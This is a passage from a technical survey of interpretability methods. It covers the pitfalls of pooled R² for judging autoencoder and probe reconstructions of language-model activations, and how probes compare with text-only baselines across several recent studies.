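Suppose the pooled R² is 0.98, the component holds 97% of the variance, and the text predicts it perfectly. The R² for the remaining 3% is then only 0.01/0.03, or about 0.33. Pooled R² can also be misleadingly low. A representation that perfectly predicts everything except the component can't score above 0.03, but it would score 1 if the outliers were excluded.

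Delisle and Tan found a gap of the first kind in their autoencoders. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

Rescaling every activation to the same length also limits the effect of outliers. For one of OpenAI's published GPT-2 autoencoders, the unexplained share of variance outside the first component was 10.9 times the overall unexplained share at the original scale and 1.03 times after rescaling. Natural language autoencoders also use rescaled activations, so outliers should distort their FVE figures much less.

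### Most of the variance from one of 4,096 points

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, tested how much variance a very crude summary of the activations can explain. He sorted a million activations from Pythia-70M into 4,096 clusters, then replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. The centres explained 85.7% of the variance at layer 3 and 72.0% at layer 4. With 16,384 clusters, the figures were 87.4% and 75.1%.

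Heimersheim's first figure for layer 3 was 88.9%, but he had forgotten to subtract the mean when calculating the variance. He had also compared the clusters with published autoencoder scores that used a different formula. The two formulas for the unexplained share are

$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

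The corrected results use the standard formula, shown on the left. The formula on the right calculates a ratio for each activation and averages them, so activations near the mean count for more. Suppose two activations have squared distances of 100 and 1 from the mean, and each prediction has a squared error of 1. The standard formula gives an explained share of 98%, while the other gives about 50%.

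Choosing one of 4,096 centres takes only 12 bits. If the activation's 512 dimensions varied independently and equally, the formula given earlier for natural language autoencoders implies that 12 bits could explain only about 3% of the variance. The clusters explain much more than that because a few directions hold most of the variance. In a version of Pythia-70M trained on deduplicated text, Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 82% of the variance at the same layer.

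Heimersheim's results suggest that the clusters had already captured this component. Adding its exact value to the reconstruction raised the score only from 85.7% to 86.0%. If the component's share was also about 82% on his texts, the clusters explained only about a fifth of the variance outside it.

Heimersheim's test shows that a very coarse description of the activations can score 0.86 on variance explained. It doesn't measure how much of the variance the input text explains, because he assigned clusters by looking at the activations. He described the test as a weekend experiment and didn't consider it evidence for or against sparse autoencoders, which often explain more than 90% of the variance.

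### Small directions can matter a great deal

*Variance Is Not Importance* reports that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only eight dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, which is normally in the tens, to 3,441. The outliers at the first position probably explain much of this result. Without that position, GPT-2's largest component holds only about 4% of the variance, so eight directions chosen to fit the outliers would lose most of what distinguishes ordinary tokens.

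The jump in perplexity is better evidence than the paper's more general argument, because it comes from running the model. The paper reports that sensitivity is about the same in every dimension while variance is highly concentrated, and concludes that importance must be spread broadly. But equal sensitivity would, by the paper's own formula, make importance just as concentrated as variance.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied directions that separate true statements from false ones. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each statement, then calculated the share of variance along each probe's direction. In layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe for one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated correct sums from incorrect ones well, but its direction accounted for 1.0% of the variance. The perpendicular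 direction with the most variance accounted for 33%.

For simple statements about which country a city is in, the truth direction held 14 to 29% of the variance. The difference may partly reflect the choice of texts, because truth makes up a larger share when the statements differ less in other ways. Even 1% is well above the average for the 4,096 directions, which is about 0.02%.

Probes found these directions, and Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether Llama uses them to judge statements. The same caution applies to Barenholtz's probes, which got most of their accuracy from a third or less of the activation variance.

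Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the angle between the main axes of variance and a direction that affects the output, the output matrix's vector for the token a model is about to predict. Across ten models, the average angle was 84 to 87 degrees, depending on the prompts, and 73 to 82 degrees at the last layer. An axis at 84 degrees accounts for about 1% of the direction's squared length, so a regression could predict the main axes well and miss most of what favours the chosen token.

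Guda proposes that models keep most variation away from this direction so that it doesn't interfere with the choice of token. The angles are weak evidence for that, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The directions along which the prompts differed most also affected the output. When Guda disrupted them, after setting aside the predicted token's direction, the output changed immediately. Disrupting the group with the next most variation changed the output only several tokens later.

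Errors of the same size can have very different effects. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final activation along the directions that the output matrix shrinks most. These changes moved the model's next-token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the prediction and the loss several times as much.

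The reason is that these directions carry much of the difference in score between the most likely next tokens. Raising the scores of all plausible tokens by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, but a small change in the gap between the top two can reverse their order. Errors of either kind lower R² equally if they change the activation by the same distance.

The clearest evidence comes from small networks whose correct computation is known in advance. Lampinen and colleagues gave networks 32 yes/no inputs and trained them to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard feature (whether an odd number of four other inputs were "yes"). The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the layer before the output. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters separated by the easy feature, and the hard feature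 was not visible.

The hard feature might have taken up more variance in a form that this regression couldn't detect. To check, Lampinen and colleagues regressed the activations on every possible combination of the four inputs, and a large gap remained. They then moved the activations along the hard feature's low-variance direction, which reversed the network's answers about that feature but didn't change its answers about the easy one unless the shift was extremely large.

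The unequal shares depended partly on training. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and features that were rare in the training data explained less variance than common ones. In transformers, features with more possible values tended to explain more variance. In some image networks, a harder feature, shape, explained more variance than an easier one, colour, so there is no simple way to correct for difficulty.

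*Representation biases* (2025) points out that features with large shares of the variance still contribute to a network's behaviour. Getting a complete account is difficult because features with small shares are hard to find unless researchers already know to look for them.

### Alternatives to pooled R²

Whitening gives every direction equal weight. Researchers rotate the activations onto their principal components and divide each component by its standard deviation:

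$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top (h - \bar h)$$

The columns of V are the principal components, and Λ contains their variances. After whitening, the pooled R² is the average of the components' R² values, so the score in the opening example falls from 0.99 to 0.5. This score still doesn't measure what the model uses, because equal weights are no more likely than weights based on variance to match the true sensitivities. Whitening also magnifies directions with almost no variance, where rounding errors may make up much of the signal.

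Researchers limit this magnification by adding a small constant to each variance before dividing. Delisle and Tan set the constant to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that is still about 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so the procedure mainly shrank the outlier direction and did little to equalise the rest.

In Qwen, training autoencoders on whitened activations and converting the reconstructions back to the original scale reduced the error outside the first component by 39% compared with ordinary training. The total error rose to 2.4 times its value under ordinary training, but the model's loss improved when it ran on these reconstructions. In GPT-2, whitening also slightly reduced the error outside the first component, but the loss got worse.

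Reporting a separate R² for each principal component, along with that component's share of the variance, avoids choosing weights. But this produces thousands of numbers, and a direction the model uses may be a mixture of many components. Scores along known directions, such as a truth direction or the difference between two candidate tokens, are easier to interpret, but they cover only properties researchers have thought to test.

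The most direct method is to replace the activation with the one predicted from the text, let the model continue, and measure the next-token loss. To put the result on a scale like that of R², we can compare it with the loss when the mean activation is used instead:

$$\text{share of loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 1 means the prediction works as well as the original activation, and 0 means it works no better than the mean. Ognev and colleagues used the same kind of scale for activations translated between models.

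Delisle and Tan's autoencoders show how much this measure can differ from variance explained. The table gives the variance the autoencoders left unexplained and how much the loss increased when each model ran on the reconstructions.

| Model | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside the first component | Added loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
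| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Gemma's unexplained share of variance is about 180 times Qwen's, yet Gemma's loss rose less. Excluding the first component from the calculation doesn't reliably rank the models by increase in loss either, since Pythia-70M then has the smallest error but the second-largest increase. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons show only that one can't infer the increase in loss from the variance explained.

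Within a single model, the size of an error can be a better guide to its effect on the loss. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split autoencoder errors into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation and a part that it couldn't. Each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

Loss-based scores also need a suitable comparison. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding that autoencoder errors raised the loss more than random errors of the same size, which suggested that autoencoder errors were unusually harmful. The difference disappeared in later work that compared them with shifts toward other real activations instead of shifts in random directions. Random changes may be unusually harmless, so a text-predicted activation that raises the loss less than they do may still be a poor prediction.

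The predicted activation estimates the average over all texts that share a representation, and that average may be unlike any activation the model normally produces. The model may therefore do badly with it even if it contains the right information. When researchers replace activations at only a few positions, the model may instead do well even if the prediction lacks information, because later layers can recover some of what is missing from the other positions through attention.

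Finally, average next-token loss gives little weight to rare events. If a direction affects one token in a thousand and losing it adds 2 nats to the loss on that token, the average rises by only 0.002 nats. Researchers studying a particular behaviour therefore need to measure the loss on the tokens where it occurs.

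## Do activations reveal anything that the text alone does not?

The activations of a model with fixed weights contain no information that the text lacks, because the model computes every activation from the prefix. Probes can still predict many things from these activations, including what the model is about to write and whether its answer will be right.

### The argument from information theory

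Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prefix, h(X) the activation, and Y an outside property such as the topic of the text. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase its mutual information with Y:

$$I(Y; h(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that different sentences always give different activations, much as Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for decoder-only transformers. One can then recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. They concluded that a perfect probe measures something about language, such as how much context helps to determine a word's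 part of speech, rather than anything about BERT.

The researchers' own measurements show that real probes are far from perfect. BERT's activation identifies the word, so it must hold at least as much information about part of speech as the word's fastText vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, their estimate for BERT was slightly lower than for fastText, by up to 0.13 bits. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. They also accepted that BERT might make information easier to extract, and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

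### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition that takes the predictor into account. One first chooses a family of predictors V, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information is the amount by which seeing X improves the best predictor in that family:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

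Here H_V is the lowest average log loss (minus the log of the probability given to the right answer) that any predictor in V can reach, with or without seeing X. If V contains every possible function, the difference between these two losses is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation on X can increase the difference. For example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted message, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one.

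A linear probe can gain in the same way. In the earlier example, u and v are independent properties, each +1 or −1. A linear classifier given u and v separately can only guess whether they are equal, so it has 0 bits of usable information, while one given their product is always right and has 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the product adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

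Xu and colleagues show that, for linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a suitable fixed size, usable information equals R² times the total variance of the target. So a linear regression of activations on a text representation measures how much usable information the representation holds about the activations.

To compare activations with a baseline, researchers often subtract one probe's score from the other's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe how this can mislead. Imagine an activation that records part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this activation would do worse than one on plain word vectors, even though it contains exactly what the word vectors lack. Their method gives the probe both inputs and subtracts the score for the baseline B alone:

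$$\text{score}(B \text{ and } h) - \text{score}(B)$$

This is the subtraction used in variance partitioning, but the target is the property instead of the activation. In ELMo, the ordinary comparison gave the first contextual layer 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond word vectors and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop between layers was information that the word vectors already supplied.

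### Facts about the model's own next step

The topic of a text doesn't depend on which model processes it, and neither do the properties behind the place, date, pain and emotion probes described earlier. This is partly why word vectors did so well on those probes. But a model's next word, its decision to act and its mistakes depend on its weights.

Suppose one model answers "yes" to a question and another answers "no". Someone who sees only the question and doesn't know which model received it can only guess the answer, but they could potentially determine it from that model's activations.

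For a single known model, the prefix determines the probabilities of everything the model will write. But to predict the model's behaviour from the text, a reader has to run the model or learn from examples how it behaves. The activation already contains partial results of the model's calculation, so a probe that reads it has much less to learn.

Many targets depend on both the text and the model. For example, whether an answer will be correct depends on how hard the question is and on what the model has learned. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public information, which any model can get from the question, from private information, such as whether this model recalled a fact. It separates them by testing whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's activations on the same question.

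*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found little sign in a related test that models have private information about whether their own answers are correct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. When the models read both the questions and the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' correctness. In another comparison, the two did about equally well for either model. Both models judged from text, though, so a probe might still find private information in their activations.

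### What makes a text-only baseline fair

The standard test trains one predictor (the probe) on activations and another (the baseline) on the text, using the same examples, labels and split. The baseline's text must end at the position where researchers read the activation. If it ends earlier, the probe has an advantage simply because its activations reflect more words, and if it ends later, the extra text may contain the answer.

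The probe and the baseline should also have similar numbers of input features, and researchers should tune both equally carefully. A probe with 4,000 features can fit patterns that a baseline with 50 can't, although it may also overfit more when there are few examples. Choosing the probe's layer by its test score gives the probe another unfair advantage, as explained earlier for regressions.

The baseline also needs a good representation of the text. Word counts ignore order, so a probe may beat them only because activations reflect word order. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations with three text baselines at classifying which capabilities a user's request requires. The probe reached 94% joint accuracy across three kinds of label, compared with 86% for counts of short word sequences and 84% for E5, a neural sentence encoder. On 220 requests with misleading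 wording, the probe scored 60% and the text baselines 36 to 39%. A neural encoder is therefore not always the strongest text baseline, and the gap between the probe and the baselines depends heavily on the test texts.

### Story events that the model hasn't written yet

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) nearly met these conditions in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, all from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the outside world, or some combination. Linear probes then predicted the labels of later events from the activations at the end of each event.

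The text baseline used 3,072-dimensional embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-2. The text ended at the same character as the activation, and both predictors used the same stories and fitting procedure. Jung and colleagues tried one embedding of the whole story so far and an average of embeddings of its parts. The table gives the average precision for predicting the next event, a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the base rate for a predictor that ignores its input. The first two columns are calculated from the differences they report.

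| Model | Base rate | Better text embedding | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The probe did better in all four models, by 0.04 to 0.09, but the text embeddings alone gave 57 to 81% of its improvement over the base rate. In three of the models, an embedding of just the last three sentences did better than both main baselines, so the probe's lead over the best text embedding was smaller than the table shows.

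For events after the next one, the probes did not significantly outperform both text embeddings, although they still beat the base rate for at least four events ahead. Jung and colleagues suggest that unresolved conflicts and relationships in the story make some kinds of later event more likely, and a text embedding can capture those too. Later events also depend on words that will be sampled partly at random, which neither the probes nor the embeddings can predict. We would expect an advantage limited to the next event if the activations mainly add information about the model's own next step. Jung and colleagues note that stronger text predictors remain untested.

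### Decisions before and after written reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) predicts whether Qwen3-8B, after reading part of a group conversation, decides to speak or stay silent. The model decides either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. The text baseline uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to those that appear in many texts. Scores are AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

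| When Mendi and Bent read the activation | Activations | Word counts from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before written reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| After written reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Before an immediate decision, after fine-tuning | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the reasoning began, the probe and the baseline were effectively tied, since scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between repeated splits. The probe stayed near the baseline through three-quarters of the reasoning and improved sharply only at the end. This suggests that the model usually hadn't decided before it began to write. In a separate test on full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, the activations carried a modest early signal beyond the text.

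Activations beat the baseline after the reasoning, but the comparison is unfair because by then they reflect everything the model has written, while the baseline still uses only the prompt. If the reasoning concludes that the assistant should stay silent, a classifier based on word counts could detect that too. Mendi and Bent similarly warn that their probes for the reasons behind a decision may only recover the explanation the model has just written.

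The immediate decision comes from a version of Qwen that Mendi and Bent fine-tuned to output one of two symbols, and both predictors are based on the same prompt. A model's scores for the two symbols are linear functions of its final normalised activation, so a linear probe on a late enough layer almost reads the output directly. This helps explain the probe's near-perfect score. The result shows how badly word counts can predict a decision the model has in effect already made, but not that a better text-based predictor, trained on many of the model's decisions, would also fail.

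### Types of reasoning step

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations distinguish the kinds of step in a model's written solutions to math problems. They used GPT-5 to divide the solutions into passages and give each passage one of eight labels, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 84 passages.

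For Qwen3-8B, a probe on the average activation of a passage had an AUC of 0.937. The better of two word-count classifiers reached 0.849, and a classifier that used only the passage's position reached 0.718. The probe's lead over word counts was similar in Gemma4-31B, at 0.097, but only 0.041 in Qwen2.5-7B. The probes also had high AUCs on passages whose vocabulary suggested a different kind of step, including 0.919 for Qwen3-8B.

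The probe outperformed the word-count classifiers in all three models, but the classifiers used only the passage, while the activations also reflected the problem and all the earlier steps. Jeong and colleagues show that this context matters. When they stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the activation there matched the passage's label less well. A text baseline with the same context might narrow the gap.

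GPT-5 also assigned the labels by reading the text. A text reader that reproduced its judgments would always be right, so the activations can't contain anything about these labels that the text lacks. The probe's advantage therefore concerns usable information. It shows that Qwen and Gemma make the type of step easier for a linear classifier to read.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant details

Irrelevant details can also influence a model. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses 155 physics problems, each in four versions that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the answer. One problem asks for an object's kinetic energy and also mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Software checked that the detail couldn't affect the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that problem correctly every time, but the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by a factor of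 nearly three as the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

Mishra and colleagues called a set sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 nats. Half of the 140 sets they labelled for Qwen were sensitive. They then tried to predict which sets in a panel of 135 were sensitive, testing each set with a predictor trained on the others.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
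| Probe on layer 18, before the model answers | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the model's next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Comparison of the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| TF-IDF word counts from the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Language model acting as judge | 0.480 |

The probe beat every predictor based on text. It was not statistically distinguishable from entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The difference between the two was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. With the false-alarm rate held at 10%, entropy did slightly better, missing 64% of the sensitive sets while the probe missed 71%.

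Computing entropy requires running the model, so it isn't a text-only baseline. The tie therefore shows that researchers may not need the activations if they can see the model's output probabilities, but it doesn't show that the text contains the same usable information. In a test close to conditional probing, Mishra and colleagues also added activations to a predictor that combined nine measurements, including entropy and prompt length. This raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for the gain just included zero.

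Sensitivity depends partly on the problem and partly on the model. Of the same 140 sets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive on 32, and Qwen was also sensitive on 25 of those. If the two models' sensitivities were unrelated, we'd expect an overlap of about 16. A text reader could therefore learn something from problems that mislead models in general, but it would also need to learn what misleads Qwen.

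The probe's lead over text may be somewhat overstated. Mishra and colleagues report the score from the best of 28 layers without correcting for that selection. For 71% of the sets, the training data included other sets built on a similar template. When they held out a whole area of physics, the probe's score was no longer distinguishable from scores with shuffled labels.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

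In natural text, nobody knows exactly what a reader could infer from the words. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to the text. Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea added one of eight directions to its residual stream at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. The text looked ordinary, but each direction slightly changed the choice of words.

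The setup allowed Jerpelea to calculate how likely each direction was at any point, given the text so far. Let $b_t(j)$ be the probability that direction j is active at token t, and $T_{ij}$ the chance of moving from direction i to j. The update is

$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}\, P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that Gemma writes token $x_t$ while direction j is active. An observer with these probabilities guesses the active direction correctly 76% of the time.

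Jerpelea then trained a model with 110 million parameters on the documents alone and used ridge regression to predict the observer's eight probabilities from the model's activations. On held-out documents, the probe on the best layer had an R² of 0.49. This is the share of variance explained in the probabilities, not in the activations.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks that the model had learned how the hidden variable moves, because a control model reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The control's training text used the same eight directions, but each switch went to one of the other seven at random instead of following the ring. The control had therefore learned how the directions affect word choice, but not the order they follow. A second control, trained on text without any added directions, had a low R².

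So only about 0.08 of the 0.49 can be credited to learning the order of the ring. A model could get the rest by recognising the directions from their effects on the text. The trained model and the control scored the same before the first switch in a document, where the order of the ring makes no difference, which supports this reading. But Jerpelea compared single models, so the gap of 0.08 could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

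The arrangement of the activations revealed more than R² did. Jerpelea averaged the trained model's activations for each direction before the first switch, then tested how well the eight averages fit a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fit best in the trained model but ranked near the middle in both controls.

The experiment has no simple text-only baseline, so we don't know how much of the 0.41 could be reached with word counts or a sentence embedding. The observer also uses only the words and its knowledge of how Gemma wrote them, and its R² is 1 by definition.

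### When a stronger text reader catches up

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that the advantage of activations over text can disappear when the text baseline is stronger. It studies a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times, and tries to predict whether an answer will be correct from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. Among responses that hadn't yet stated an answer, a probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for TF-IDF on the same text, a statistically significant gap. But a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than TF-IDF did, and across questions the activations didn't outperform every text-based predictor. The activations did still carry a signal about which of two answers to the same question was correct.

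In principle, a strong enough text reader can always match the score of a probe on the model's activations, because it could contain a copy of the model, run it on the prefix and apply the same probe. A probe that outscores a text baseline has therefore beaten that particular baseline, not every possible text reader. If the probe predicts something outside the model, its higher score shows that the model has done some processing that the baseline hasn't, though another model could well do the same processing. If it predicts the model's own behaviour, the higher score may also show that the activation contains results specific to that model's weights.

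Activations from an equally capable model with different weights, run on the same text, would help to tell these apart. If they predict the target's behaviour as well as the target's own activations do, the signal probably comes from the text or from processing the models share. None of the four main comparisons above includes this baseline.

Even if a probe outperformed another model, that wouldn't show that the probed model uses the information. Jung and colleagues tested whether it does by adding their probe's direction for social events to the residual stream as a model wrote new stories. In OLMo, adding the direction at the strongest setting raised the share of social events by 26 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 33. Gemma's probes had the highest scores of the four models, but the same procedure didn't provide this control. At the higher strengths, adding and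 subtracting the direction both reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories broke down.
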